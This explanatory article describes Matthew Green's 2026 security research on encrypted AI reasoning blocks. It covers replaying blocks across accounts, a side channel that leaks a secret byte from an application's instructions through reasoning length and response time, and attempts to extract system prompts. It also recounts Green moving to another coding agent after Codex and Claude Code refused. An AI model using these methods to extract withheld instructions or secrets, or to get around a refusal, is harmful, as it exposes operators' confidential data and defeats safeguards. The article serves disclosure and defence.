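# Matthew Green's May 2026 finding that encrypted AI reasoning blocks can be reused in other sessions

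## What encrypted reasoning blocks are and why APIs return them

On 29 May 2026, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green reported in a blog post, *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted encrypted records of their models' private reasoning in sessions other than the ones that produced them, and even in different customer accounts. Green thought the finding minor. In August, a team led from Tübingen used the same property to recover hidden reasoning from models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as described in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026).

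These records come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they write an answer. The step-by-step text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A model typically uses it to restate the question, try an approach, check intermediate results and abandon what fails. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) for this text. Customers pay for all these tokens but cannot read them. Someone using ChatGPT in a browser sees at most a summary.

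Companies that build software on a model reach it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The provider, the company that sells access to the model, sends the customer the whole reasoning trace in encrypted form, called an encrypted reasoning block. The customer can't read the block, but the provider asks the customer to return it unchanged with a later request. Green was surprised to discover this when he was connecting a hobby AI agent to Anthropic's model Claude and got an error message about the "signature" on a "thinking" block.

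### One task, two requests

An agent is a program that lets a model use tools, such as a search engine or a booking system, until it has finished a task. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures*, a documentation page for developers, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check the status of flight AA100 and, if the flight is late, to book a taxi for two hours before departure. The customer's program sends the first request, which contains the user's words and descriptions of two tools, one for looking up flights and one for booking taxis. The model reasons that it needs the flight's status first. It cannot look that up itself, so it responds with a call to the flight tool. The provider attaches an encrypted reasoning block to the call, and this response completes the first request.

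The customer's program runs the lookup, which shows that the flight now leaves at noon. It then sends a second request containing the user's original words, the model's tool call, the block exactly as it arrived and the result of the lookup. The provider's server restores the reasoning from the block, and the model continues from where it stopped and calls the taxi tool to book a taxi for 10 a.m. The second response also includes a block, so the program has to send both blocks when it reports the booking in a third request.

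In a task this short, the model could work everything out again. In a long debugging job with dozens of tool calls, starting afresh after each one would be slow and expensive, and the model might well reach a different conclusion the second time. *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for developers, describes a tool call as a pause in the middle of a single response, so the earlier reasoning has to be present when the response resumes. Anthropic therefore requires customers to return the blocks while a tool-using response is in progress, and forbids them to edit, reorder or partly drop the latest run of blocks. Google's Gemini 3 models return an error if a required block is missing.

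Outside tool use, the providers mostly recommend rather than require returning the blocks. But newer models make more use of old reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 ignored reasoning from before the user's latest message, but GPT-5.6 reads it. Anthropic made the same change with Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Google did so with Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *사고 서명*, a newer, Korean edition of Google's page. A block may therefore travel back and forth many times in one session, long after the tool call it accompanied.

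### Why the customer carries the reasoning

This traffic would be unnecessary if the provider kept the trace on its own servers, but many APIs are stateless and keep no record of the conversation. The customer's program sends the full history each time, so that any free server can handle any request. With Anthropic's Messages API, for example, customers return the thinking blocks with each exchange, along with the earlier messages, the tool descriptions and the standing instructions. Panfilov and colleagues say the main reason for this design is that it saves storage. They also infer that it is convenient, since a block that works with several models lets a customer switch models mid-conversation, or lets the provider reroute a request, without losing the reasoning.

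OpenAI lets customers choose whether it stores their responses. If it does, a customer can refer to the previous response by an identifier in the next request, and no encrypted text needs to be sent back and forth. If the customer turns storage off, the response includes the encrypted reasoning by default.

Some customers can use only the second arrangement. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Customers with sensitive data can apply for an exemption called zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes this as a commitment not to keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. A reasoning trace is full of material from the prompt, so storing it between requests would mean keeping much of what OpenAI had promised to discard. OpenAI therefore treats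 these customers' requests as stateless and returns the blocks to them.

Oddly, the customers who chose the strictest privacy terms end up storing text they cannot read about their own data. They may keep it for a long time. Google's blocks do not expire, and Google tells developers they can save a conversation with its blocks and resume it in a later session.

### The reasons for hiding the trace

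Statelessness explains why the trace travels. It does not explain the encryption, since a customer could just as easily send back plain text.

OpenAI set the pattern of hiding the reasoning trace with o1, its first reasoning model. The company's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024), gave safety as the first reason. A trace might let OpenAI see what a model is doing, for instance whether it is trying to manipulate the user, but only if the model can write freely. OpenAI therefore would not train the trace to follow company policy or to please anyone, and without that training it may contain things that OpenAI does not want to show users. The company also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages. Users would get a summary written by a model instead.

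Later research supports the monitoring part of this argument. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But OpenAI could monitor traces equally well if customers could read them too. The argument supports leaving the trace untrained, and it supports hiding the trace only because an untrained one may be unpleasant or embarrassing.

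Competitive advantage is a much more direct reason for secrecy. A rival that collects enough reasoning traces can train its own model on them, a practice called distillation, and gain some of the original's ability at a fraction of the cost. This motive is now prominent in the documentation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for API customers, says of distillation, "We encrypt Claude's thinking blocks to prevent this." Anthropic also argues that a model trained this way can inherit dangerous capabilities without the safeguards against, for example, cyberattacks. Some of its newer models may also refuse to write out their reasoning in the visible answer. OpenAI likewise describes its current limits on reusing blocks as safeguards against distillation. Google's developer pages focus on how the blocks help with continuity and performance.

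If the provider is worried about distillation, the customer is one of the people it is hiding the trace from. This is unusual for encrypted storage. A thief who steals an encrypted laptop has the disk but no access to the key. Here the provider holds the key, but the customer holds the ciphertext and can have the provider's server decrypt it at any time by sending an ordinary request. The server gives the decrypted text to the model, not the customer, so the trace stays secret only if the model doesn't repeat it.

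### What each provider calls the block

The three companies have different names for much the same thing. Anthropic's term, "signature", is the most confusing, because the signature on a thinking block is the encrypted reasoning itself.

| Provider | Name in its documentation | Where the encrypted text sits | What the customer can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reasoning item | a property named "encrypted_content" | a summary, on request |
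| Anthropic | thinking block | a field named "signature" | a summary on request; on many newer models nothing by default |
| Google | thought signature | a field attached to part of the response, such as a tool call | an optional summary |

Anthropic has a second type, the redacted thinking block, for passages it withholds for safety reasons. These blocks have no readable part, and customers must send them back like the others. According to Google's *Gemini가 생각 중*, each thought step in Google's Interactions API has an encrypted signature, even when the model has barely reasoned, but the summary may be empty.

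The summaries can't replace the trace when a model continues a task. At Anthropic, a separate model writes them, and the reasoning model never sees them. If the API returns a block with its readable field empty and the customer later sends that block back, the server uses the encrypted copy and ignores any text the customer added to the field.

### Authenticated encryption

Providers need to hide the trace, and they also want to reject any block that someone has altered. With some ciphers, a person can change a bit of the decrypted text by changing the matching bit of the encrypted text, without being able to read either. A customer who could do this to a reasoning block might plant false reasoning, which the model would then use as if it had generated it.

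Authenticated encryption does both jobs. The provider computes

Encrypt(K, N, A, P) = (C, T)

where K is a secret key that only the provider has and P is the plaintext, here the reasoning trace. N is a number that the provider uses once and never again under the same key, so that encrypting the same trace twice gives two different results. C is the ciphertext. T, the tag, is a short check value that nobody can compute without K. That leaves A, the associated data: information that the scheme does not hide but does include in the calculation of the tag. When the block comes back, the server computes

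Decrypt(K, N, A, C, T) = P if T is the right tag for N, A and C, and an error otherwise.

Altering a single character of the ciphertext, the number or the tag leads to an error. So does supplying a different A.

Suppose a provider sets A to the account number of whoever makes the request. A block made for account 17 has a tag computed with 17. If account 18 sends that block, the server checks the tag using 18, finds a mismatch and rejects the block. The block doesn't need to contain the account number, because the server already knows who is calling. If A is instead empty, or contains only labels stored in the block, such as the model name and key number, the check succeeds for any sender in any conversation, wherever the provider uses that key.

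Authenticated encryption lets a provider verify that a block is genuine and intact. Checking that the block also belongs to the current conversation depends on what the designers put into the associated data, A, or on a separate check. Green's finding that old blocks worked in new sessions and other accounts is therefore compatible with encryption that worked as designed. All three providers now document limits on where a block may be reused.

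### What Green inferred about the formats

Green had no inside knowledge of either company's system and worked by examining blocks and sending altered ones back. Each block had at its core a random-looking string, which was longer when the model had done more thinking. Changing any part that looked like ciphertext produced a recognisable error. These results are good evidence for some kind of authenticated encryption, but much weaker evidence about which kind.

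Green drew a diagram of a GPT-5.5 block from OpenAI by assuming it follows Fernet, a public format for encrypted tokens, and called the diagram partly a guess. A Fernet token contains a version number, a timestamp, a random starting value (which serves as N), the ciphertext and a check code. The published format has no field for associated data, so if OpenAI follows it closely, the company would have to record the customer's identity inside the encrypted text or check it some other way.

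Green found Anthropic's format "wildly overcomplicated". It has several opaque fields that are linked, so changing one of them, or swapping in the same field from another block, causes an error, though the customer can freely edit everything around them. The "signature" seems to contain no cryptographic signature, which is a value that one party makes with a private key and anyone can check with a public one. Green ran several tests on a 64-byte field that might have been one and came to think it was not. Anthropic's documentation also supports this. The company states there that the "signature" field holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, and that the API uses it to verify that Claude produced the block, which an authentication tag is enough to do.

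The starting values in Anthropic's blocks are 12 bytes long. Green suspected from this that the blocks use GCM or ChaCha, two widely used encryption methods that commonly take a value of that length, and thought the length was "probably a bit too short". Green did not elaborate, but short values are usually a concern because they can repeat. If a provider picks them at random for an enormous number of blocks under one key, the risk of using the same value twice grows, and a repeat weakens the protection.

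Panfilov and colleagues similarly describe the blocks as a header that may name the model, block type, version and key, followed by a one-time number, a tag and the ciphertext. They cite Green for this, so their description is not an independent reading of the formats. They report that no provider had published a detailed account of its scheme as of July 2026.

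## Green's replay test: old blocks accepted in new sessions and accounts

The error message about a "signature" interested Green as a cryptographer. A company that protects data against tampering presumably thinks tampering could do some harm, and Green wanted to know what harm anyone could do with a thinking block. The investigation took a weekend, about twenty hours of work and 5 million tokens of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which Green used to run the experiments. Green ran so many that Codex at one point stopped and sent Green to an OpenAI page to upload pictures of a driver's license. The post was first titled *Fooling around with encrypted reasoning blobs*, and the replay test was similarly informal. Green tried many things and described what happened, but published no success rates for replays and no list of the models involved.

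### From altered blocks to old ones

Both companies' servers rejected altered blocks, so Green's remaining option was to send a genuine block, unaltered, in a different session or account. Cryptographers call this a replay.

Replays are an old problem because authenticated encryption doesn't stop them by itself. Suppose a bank branch sends head office an encrypted order to pay Bob £100, and Bob records the message in transit. Although he can't read it or change the amount, he can send it again, and if head office checks only that the order is genuine, it will pay him another £100. The usual remedy is to have the check also cover something that makes each message valid only once, such as a serial number.

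Green resent an older block within its own session and got no visible error. A block from one session also worked in another, even under a different account, so one customer could send a block that the provider had issued to someone else. This held for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Green could also move blocks between OpenAI's models. When he tried this with Anthropic's models, he wrote that "The Claudes got fussy about this" but did not explain what he meant.

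The tag on Green's blocks evidently didn't cover a block's exact place in the conversation, its session or its account. If the associated data, A, had included the block's place, the replay within a session would have failed. A session number in A would have stopped the move to a new session, and an account number would have stopped the move to a new account. Anthropic has since added a check of this kind for some accounts and models, which returns an error if the customer has changed anything before a thinking block.

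Part of this portability was already public. Anthropic's developer guide *Building with extended thinking* stated in April 2026 that signatures made on Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI would work on the other two. A company that uses Claude through Amazon does so with an Amazon account, so for its blocks to work on Anthropic's API, they must be valid under a second, unrelated account, unless Anthropic can link the two. Green's cross-account result for Claude therefore looks more like a side effect of this feature than an oversight, although the guide covered only moving blocks between platforms and didn't address use by other customers.

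The same guide shows that Claude models could differ in which blocks they handled. If a customer started a conversation with Claude Mythos Preview and continued it with a model that did not support Mythos's thinking format, the API removed the Mythos blocks. Green may have seen something similar, or he may have seen errors.

In July, Panfilov and colleagues tested movement between models more systematically. Every Claude model they tried could use blocks from every other, except that only Fable 5 could use Fable 5's. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from all the earlier OpenAI models in the test, while GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini could use only their own. Google's Gemini models, which Green had not tested, could all use each other's blocks. Differences between the two tests may explain why Anthropic looks more permissive than OpenAI here, the reverse of Green's result. The July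 test measured whether the receiving model responded to what was in the block, while Green's remark about OpenAI was about whether blocks could be replayed at all. The models were also different, and either company could have changed its system in between.

### Accepted and used are different things

A customer can't tell from a successful request whether the model saw the replayed block's contents. The server has verified the block and probably decrypted it, but may have discarded the contents before they reached the model. Green, borrowing a phrase from GPT-5.5, said a replayed block may be accepted but not "semantically active".

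Before Green's post, a customer who wanted to spread one conversation over OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and the reseller OpenRouter asked on OpenAI's developer forum whether the blocks would still work when moved between them. In that thread, *How stateless is reasoning.encrypted_content?*, a respondent offered a block for someone in another organisation to send in and complained that nobody had yet done so. The respondent also warned that whoever tried it might not be able to tell whether OpenAI had simply dropped the block.

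The providers openly dropped blocks, because many of their older models ignored reasoning from before the user's latest message. OpenAI's cookbook, a collection of examples for developers, told customers they could send all their old reasoning back "for ease" anyway. In January 2026, two users of the forum Hacker News, jumploops and EnPissant, argued over this passage. The complaint was that a developer who sends a block expects it to have an effect.

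So what happened to a replayed block could depend on the model and on whether the server counted the block as part of the current turn. This partly explains why the models Green tested varied wildly in how they processed replayed blocks, and why they usually "quietly absorbed" them with no sign of any effect.

When an answer didn't mention the replayed reasoning, the server may have discarded it, or the model may have read it and found nothing in it to mention. Green could not tell which had happened from an ordinary answer, and without counts nobody else can work out how often each occurred.

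### A number surfaces in another account

To show that a model had used a block, Green needed output that could only have come from that block. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* includes one example, with GPT-5.5. In one session, the model reasoned about a number presented as a US social security number. Green then replayed the encrypted block in a new session on a different account, and the same number appeared in the answer "with no prompting".

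This is good evidence, even though it is a single case. A model picking a nine-digit social security number at random would have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching the right one. Models tend to favour stock examples such as 123-45-6789, so a coincidence would be more plausible if Green's number were one of those. Even then, it would be odd for a social security number to appear in a session where nobody had asked for one. A stricter experiment would have run the second session many times both with and without the block, and compared how often the number appeared.

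Green also asked, about the same result, "who the hell is Mike?" Apparently the output included a name he did not recognize. If the name was not in the original reasoning, the model had mixed its own material with the contents of the block, and its answer was not an exact copy of the trace. Green did not investigate this further.

Green reported that Anthropic accepted blocks from other accounts, but the one published example of content carrying over came from an OpenAI model. His published evidence therefore left open the possibility that Anthropic's server verified another account's block and then discarded it. The August study removed this doubt by recovering reasoning from Claude blocks.

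Green's real aim was to extract something the model was meant to withhold. The social security number did not qualify, since the model would apparently repeat it. So Green asked models to think about very sensitive secrets without showing them to the user, then replayed the blocks in a second session set up to be as cooperative as possible about revealing them. There was some evidence that the blocks contained the secrets, but the models mostly followed the instruction not to show them, even in the new session.

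The new session had not been given the instruction, but a likely explanation is that the block contained it. A model that has just been told to keep a secret tends to mention this in its reasoning, so the trace may have contained both the secret and a reminder not to reveal it. Green did not offer this explanation and could not have checked it without the decrypted traces. If it is correct, replaying a block can carry over some of the instruction's effect on the model along with the data.

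From the replays, Green concluded only that "stuff I can make the model say in plaintext" might also end up in the encrypted blocks. Green still believed that some wording would make a model reveal the withheld information, but could not find that wording and published partly so that someone else would try. A companion test was better at extracting secrets because it measured how long the model reasoned instead of trying to read what it wrote.

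### Customers whose blocks OpenAI refused

Green's cross-account result for OpenAI is hard to reconcile with the experience of several groups of customers, who had found that OpenAI rejected blocks from elsewhere. One group had built a product feature to handle these rejections.

LiteLLM makes software that spreads a company's requests over several model accounts so that none reaches its usage limit. In February 2026, its customers began to see failures partway through conversations. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Incident Report*, traced these failures to reasoning blocks. A first request to gpt-5.1-codex might go to an Azure account in the eastern United States, which returned a block. If LiteLLM then sent the follow-up request to an account in western Europe, that account rejected the block with the message "Encrypted content organization_id did not match the target organization."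 In OpenAI's system, an organisation is the unit that holds API keys and is billed for their use. The more accounts a company used, the more often this happened. LiteLLM fixed the problem by labelling each block with the account that issued it and sending follow-ups back to that account.

Individual users ran into the same refusal. In *Codex App*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had reached a usage limit while logged in through ChatGPT switched to a personal API key and could not resume the session, with the same error about the organisation. In another thread, *Unable to use apikey to resume a session that was chatgpt*, the server reported only that it could not verify the block. The problem continued after Green's post. Schmalbach's *Chinese Codex API Resellers Have a New Problem* describes services that pool many ChatGPT subscriptions and sell access to them. In July, the developers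 of one pooling program noted that encrypted reasoning was tied to the account that produced it, and that switching accounts caused a mismatch.

It is unclear how this fits with Green's report. Green's two OpenAI accounts might have belonged to the same organisation, so an organisation check would have accepted the block, although "a different account altogether" suggests otherwise. OpenAI might also have applied the check only to some models or some ways of accessing its system. The August study supports this second explanation, because Panfilov and colleagues decoded blocks, including some from OpenAI's Codex models, that were published by strangers who were presumably outside the researchers' organisation. Uneven checking might also help explain why OpenAI told Green that it could not reproduce the report, though nobody outside the company can confirm that.

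OpenAI had thought of tying blocks to customers before Green's finding. It had a check on the organisation months earlier, but blocks got past it.

### One key or several

From the replays, Green inferred that each provider was "probably using a single global key" for all the reasoning it sent out. This is a natural guess, because if a block still opens in another account, the server can't be choosing the key based on which account sends it. But the server may use several keys and find the right one another way, for instance from a label in the block. Four simple designs would behave as follows when account 18 sends a block made for account 17.

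| Design | What happens to the block |
|---|---|
| One key for everyone, no check on the account | The server decrypts and accepts it |
| Many keys, with a label in each block for the right one, no check on the account | The server looks up the key, decrypts the block and accepts it |
| One key for everyone, with the account recorded inside the encrypted text | The server decrypts the block, finds the wrong account and can report a mismatch |
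| A different key for each account, chosen by who is calling | Decryption fails, and the server can't tell the block from an altered one |

Green's replays are strong evidence that there is no account check, but only weak evidence about the number of keys. A design with many keys and no account check would also accept the replayed blocks. The replays are also weak evidence for Green's remark that the key was "not frequently changing", because older blocks would keep working if a provider changed its key every week and kept the old ones.

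For Anthropic, the design with labels is a live possibility, since the block headers that Panfilov and colleagues describe may name a key.

The case for a shared key is stronger for OpenAI, and the best evidence is its refusals. If a server tried to open a block with the wrong organisation's key, the tag check would fail without showing that the organisation was the problem. OpenAI's server named the organisation, so it must have been able to read that information in another customer's block. A respondent in *Codex App* made this argument and suggested that the blocks have an outer layer of encryption common to all customers, with the organisation recorded inside. The respondent thought there might also be a second layer, specific to each organisation, so that one breach would not expose the whole company's reasoning. Kankute and colleagues read the same message as proof that each organisation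 has its own key, but its wording fits that reading only if the organisation's identity is stored outside the part that the key protects.

Both forum users quoted the start of their blocks, and both begin with "gAAA". Tokens in Fernet, the public format that Green guessed OpenAI was using, always start this way because they open with a fixed version number and a timestamp whose first digits are zeros. The match is consistent with Green's guess, though four characters are weak evidence for a file format. A standard Fernet token has no field identifying its key, so the server must already know the key or try a few until one works. Trying a separate key for every customer would be impractical. If the outer layer is Fernet, OpenAI therefore probably opens it with one key or a small set of them.

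Later accounts state the single-key inference more firmly than the evidence allows. Green qualified it with "probably". In the August paper, Panfilov and colleagues wrote that providers "appear to be using" a single key, and credited Green with recognising this. A summary on the website of Snyk, a security company where one of them works, says "it was confirmed that providers appear to" authenticate every block under one key. The paper's experiments added a third provider and a large number of other people's blocks. That is much more evidence that blocks worked for any user, but it doesn't show whether providers use one key or several. The paper's proposed repairs allow for more than one, since providers would replace "every pre-fix signing key" and refuse blocks that carry a retired key's ID.

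### What a shared key means for zero data retention

The number of keys makes no difference to someone replaying a block, because the server does the decrypting. It matters more to customers with zero data retention, whom Green singled out. Green wrote that everyone's reasoning was "escrowed" under one key instead of protected account by account. In cryptography, escrow means that someone other than the data's owner holds a key that can decrypt it.

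Sending the reasoning to these customers in encrypted form is consistent with OpenAI's promise not to keep their prompts or responses. OpenAI keeps the key and the customer keeps the block, so neither can read the trace alone. But the trace remains readable as long as the key and a copy of the block both exist.

Suppose a hospital runs patient records through an agent under zero data retention and saves the session logs. Two years after the hospital ends its contract, someone steals the logs. If the hospital's blocks had their own key, OpenAI could have destroyed it when the contract ended, and the stolen blocks would be useless. If all customers shared one key, OpenAI could not destroy it without breaking everyone else's saved sessions. Theft of a shared key would also be worse than theft of a single account's key, because the thief could read leaked blocks from any customer instead of just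 one account.

OpenAI offers customers more control over keys in another scheme, described in its *EKM technical FAQ*. The customer holds a master key, and OpenAI obtains new working keys under it every 24 hours. OpenAI can decrypt the data only while the master key remains valid, so the customer can cut off access by revoking it. Nothing in Green's results suggests that reasoning blocks had this kind of protection.

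However, separate keys would not have solved the problem Green demonstrated. If the server looks up whichever key a block needs without checking who sent it, the thief with the hospital's logs doesn't need to steal a key. With an ordinary API account, the thief can have the server decrypt the blocks and pass them to a model. In May, the remaining obstacle was that Green could not get the model to repeat what it had been told to withhold.

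## Green's second test: leaking a secret through the length of reasoning

A company that builds a chatbot on a provider's model gives the model standing instructions, which may include things the chatbot's users should not see, such as a discount code or the rules for approving refunds. Green's second test used similar instructions, which contained a secret and a strict order never to reveal it to the user. Green checked that the model obeyed, even when he asked politely.

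Green then asked the model to do work that depended on the secret, rather than asking for the secret itself. A computer stores a secret as a string of bits, each either 0 or 1. He asked for an easy computation if a particular bit was 0 and a very long one if it was 1, with the same visible answer in both cases. The answer doesn't reveal the bit, but the reasoning trace will be longer if the bit is 1, so anyone who can measure the difference can learn it. Security researchers call such a leak a side channel.

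The trick works only if the model uses the secret in its reasoning after being told to protect it, which models often do. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), models told to write placeholders instead of personal data while reasoning still used at least one real item between 19% and 78% of the time. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed a password in its answers but often did in the summaries of its reasoning. A stricter instruction may not help. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference to how often the data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer.

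### Block size, token count and response time

Encryption hides a text's content but not its length. With the usual methods, the ciphertext is about as long as the plaintext, so a trace of several thousand words produces a much bigger block than a trace of a few lines.

Providers also report the number of reasoning tokens, because customers pay for them. OpenAI's API does this in the "reasoning_tokens" field. The reported number is a good guide to the length of the hidden text. When Panfilov and colleagues later recovered traces from all three providers' models, the median ratio of recovered tokens to billed tokens was 1.00.

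Response time indicates output length because a model generates tokens one after another at a fairly steady rate, so twice as many tokens take roughly twice as long. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, had already used this against GPT-4o over the internet. They gave the model texts to classify and explain, and the explanations tended to be longer for some categories than for others. They could infer the category from response time alone with a 74.7% success rate.

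Response time is the noisiest of the three measurements, since it also depends on the network and how busy the server is, but it is the one most attackers could get. The block and the token count go to the company that runs the chatbot, which wrote the secret into the instructions and so has no need to steal it. The chatbot's users normally see neither, but they can time a response. Green measured the waiting time as well as the length of the reasoning and found "a very similar signal" in both.

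### Reading the byte 0xA3

The secret in Green's published example was a single byte, or eight bits, with the value 0xA3. The "0x" marks a number in base 16, in which A stands for 10, so the value is 10 × 16 + 3 = 163. As a sum of powers of two, that is 128 + 32 + 2 + 1. Each power in the sum corresponds to a 1 bit, and each missing power to a 0 bit. Green read the bits starting from the lowest:

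| Power of two | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected reasoning | long | long | short | short | short | long | short | long |

For the long computation, the model had to work out a long checksum, a number calculated from a piece of data and normally used to detect errors in it. Green, who called the test "absurd", ran ten trials for each bit, 80 in all. Of these, 40 should have produced long reasoning and 40 short. To turn the measurements into bits, an attacker first has to find out how long the two computations usually take and set a dividing line between them.

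*Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* charts the results, but its text gives no error rate. It describes only this one byte in detail, though Green wrote that he had extracted other secrets from applications' instructions. The conditions were favorable because Green had written the instructions and knew the secret. But the basic effect is easy to believe without statistics, because the attacker chooses both computations and can make them as different as the model's limits allow.

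### Why repeated trials help

A single measurement can mislead. The model may stop computing the checksum and guess, or reason at length about the easy task, and a busy server can delay a short response. If some of the short cases take longer than some of the long ones, no cutoff will sort every response correctly.

Repetition helps because these accidents don't all skew the result in the same direction. Suppose one measurement gives the wrong bit 20% of the time. An attacker who measures each bit once has a 0.8⁸, or about 17%, chance of getting the whole byte right. If the attacker measures each bit ten times and takes the majority, breaking ties with a coin toss, the error rate per bit falls to about 2%, and the chance of getting the whole byte right rises to 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Averaging the measurements also works. The random variation in an average of *n* independent measurements shrinks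 with the square root of *n*, so ten measurements cut it to about a third.

Repeating the trial does not correct errors that recur every time. If the model miscounts and always looks at the fourth bit when asked for the third, ten trials will all give the same wrong answer.

### The search for system prompts

An API customer can see all three signals but already knows the secrets in its own instructions. Green therefore hoped to recover the system prompts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which are the instructions the provider places before a conversation. He planned to ask true-or-false questions about the first letter, then the second, and so on. Five well-chosen questions can identify one of 26 letters, so a prompt of a thousand letters would take about 5,000 questions, or 50,000 requests at ten trials each.

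Codex and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, refused to help extract confidential information, even though Green had by then proved his identity. He switched to another coding agent, OpenCode, running the Chinese model Kimi 2.6, which did not refuse. The search produced a series of apparent discoveries, which Kimi praised lavishly but which all turned out to be false. Green concluded that neither the GPT-5 models nor Claude had a system prompt when used through the API, although both would claim to have one and would invent a plausible text if pushed.

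The length of the reasoning depends on what the model takes the secret to be, which is a more serious problem for the method than noise. If there is no prompt but the model settles on "Y" as the first letter of one, the measurements may point clearly and repeatedly to "Y" and would look the same as a real result.

Green's conclusion seems right for Claude. Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts* describes the prompts used in the company's web, desktop and mobile apps and says that updates to them do not apply to the API.

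It is probably too strong in OpenAI's case. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API and got the right answer. A model can't learn today's date from its training, so OpenAI must have supplied it. Another user, Tommy Hughes, got GPT-5 to produce a short prompt containing the date and a setting for "oververbosity". Green found that models invent prompts, so this text alone is weak evidence. But in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer on OpenAI's forum later quoted nearly the same settings from GPT-5.2, including "oververbosity". The two models are unlikely to have invented the same settings independently, although the newer one could have picked up the wording from the web. Green may also have tested models that OpenAI handled differently.

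Green joked about finding the instruction that tells a model not to talk about goblins. The instruction exists, but it was hardly a secret. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 used goblin metaphors oddly often, so the company added an instruction against them to Codex. OpenAI also published a command that lets users remove it.

Green did not try the method on the ChatGPT or Claude websites, which have system prompts, and called extracting them "a maybe". Claude's website would be a good place for a test, because Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, and a researcher could compare the recovered letters with the published text.

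### Later evidence on length and timing

Length can reveal a secret even when nobody has asked the model to encode it that way. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave six models a secret digit to protect, then sent them ordinary requests taken from real users' conversations. For each model, they trained a program to guess the digit from the length of the response. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The program was right 22.5% of the time for GPT-5.4 nano, 53.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 68.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with the other three models in between. When the researchers shuffled the digits in the training data, the programs did no better than chance.

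The test was small, with 80 cases per model, and it measured visible answers instead of hidden reasoning. It therefore supports Green's general point but doesn't repeat his experiment. It goes further in one respect, since Green had to tell the model to work longer for a 1 than for a 0.

Fairoze and colleagues also ran a test more like Green's, in which a secret that the model would not state on request controlled something an outsider could observe. They induced personal assistants built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to encode the digits of a social security number in a harmless-looking feature of their replies. This recovered the full number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude and 29 of 70 with Gemini, although neither model disclosed it when asked directly. The Gemini result is the better evidence of a hidden leak, because Claude also wrote the number out openly in 69 of its 70 trials.

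Other studies are relevant to the timing. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports that a program running on the same machine as a model could estimate the length of the model's responses from how long they took to generate. The program could also detect refusals if they were shorter than ordinary answers. *SkillWatermark* (2026), a study of agents' encrypted internet traffic, is closer to Green's case because it deals with reasoning. It sought to delay an agent's response without changing anything else, but found that telling the agent to think carefully also changed the amount of traffic.

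These studies give good support for each step of Green's method: models reason about secrets they have been told to protect, longer reasoning takes more time, and outsiders can measure that time. None of them combined the steps as Green did, by making a protected secret control the length of hidden reasoning. It is still unknown how often the method would succeed against a real chatbot, with real network delays and instructions the attacker has never seen.

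### Why better encryption would not stop the leak

Green's replays worked because a server accepted an old block outside the session that produced it. The length test doesn't involve sending a block back. The user makes a request and measures the response, so tying every block to one account and session wouldn't affect the result. Keeping the reasoning on the provider's servers would remove one of the three signals, the block, but not the token count or the response time.

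Anthropic told Green that it saw no security implications in side channels. A provider that wanted to close this one could try to hide the signals by padding all blocks to a standard size, though it would then have to send more data. It could also stop reporting the number of reasoning tokens, but *EchoCoT* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers could still estimate that number from their total billed usage.

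Time is the hardest to hide. *FeatureBleed* (2026), which describes a timing leak in AI hardware, proposes delaying every response until the longest possible processing time has passed. That may be tolerable for a system whose slowest response takes a fraction of a second. But a reasoning model may need a few seconds for one question and many minutes for another, and few customers would accept the longer wait every time. Rounding response times up to a few fixed values would add less delay, but an attacker could choose two computations whose times differ enough to round to different values.

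Green suggested that models apply "policy gates", checks on whether a request is acceptable, before they reason about it, but he acknowledged that applying such a check often requires reasoning. A simple filter might catch a request that openly mentions a secret bit, but an attacker can phrase the same request in many other ways, and recognising them requires working out what the request would make the model do. If the model can see the secret while it does this, the check itself may take longer for one value of the secret than for another.

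A separate model could check the request without seeing the secret, so the time it took could not depend on the secret's value. But that model would still have to distinguish attacks from ordinary work. Suppose a bank asks its agent to glance at each customer's account and investigate thoroughly if there are missed payments. Like Green's request, this one calls for a little work in one case and a lot in the other, depending on private data. If the model blocked every such request, it would block much of what people use agents for.

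## The August 2026 study: turning accepted blocks into readable text

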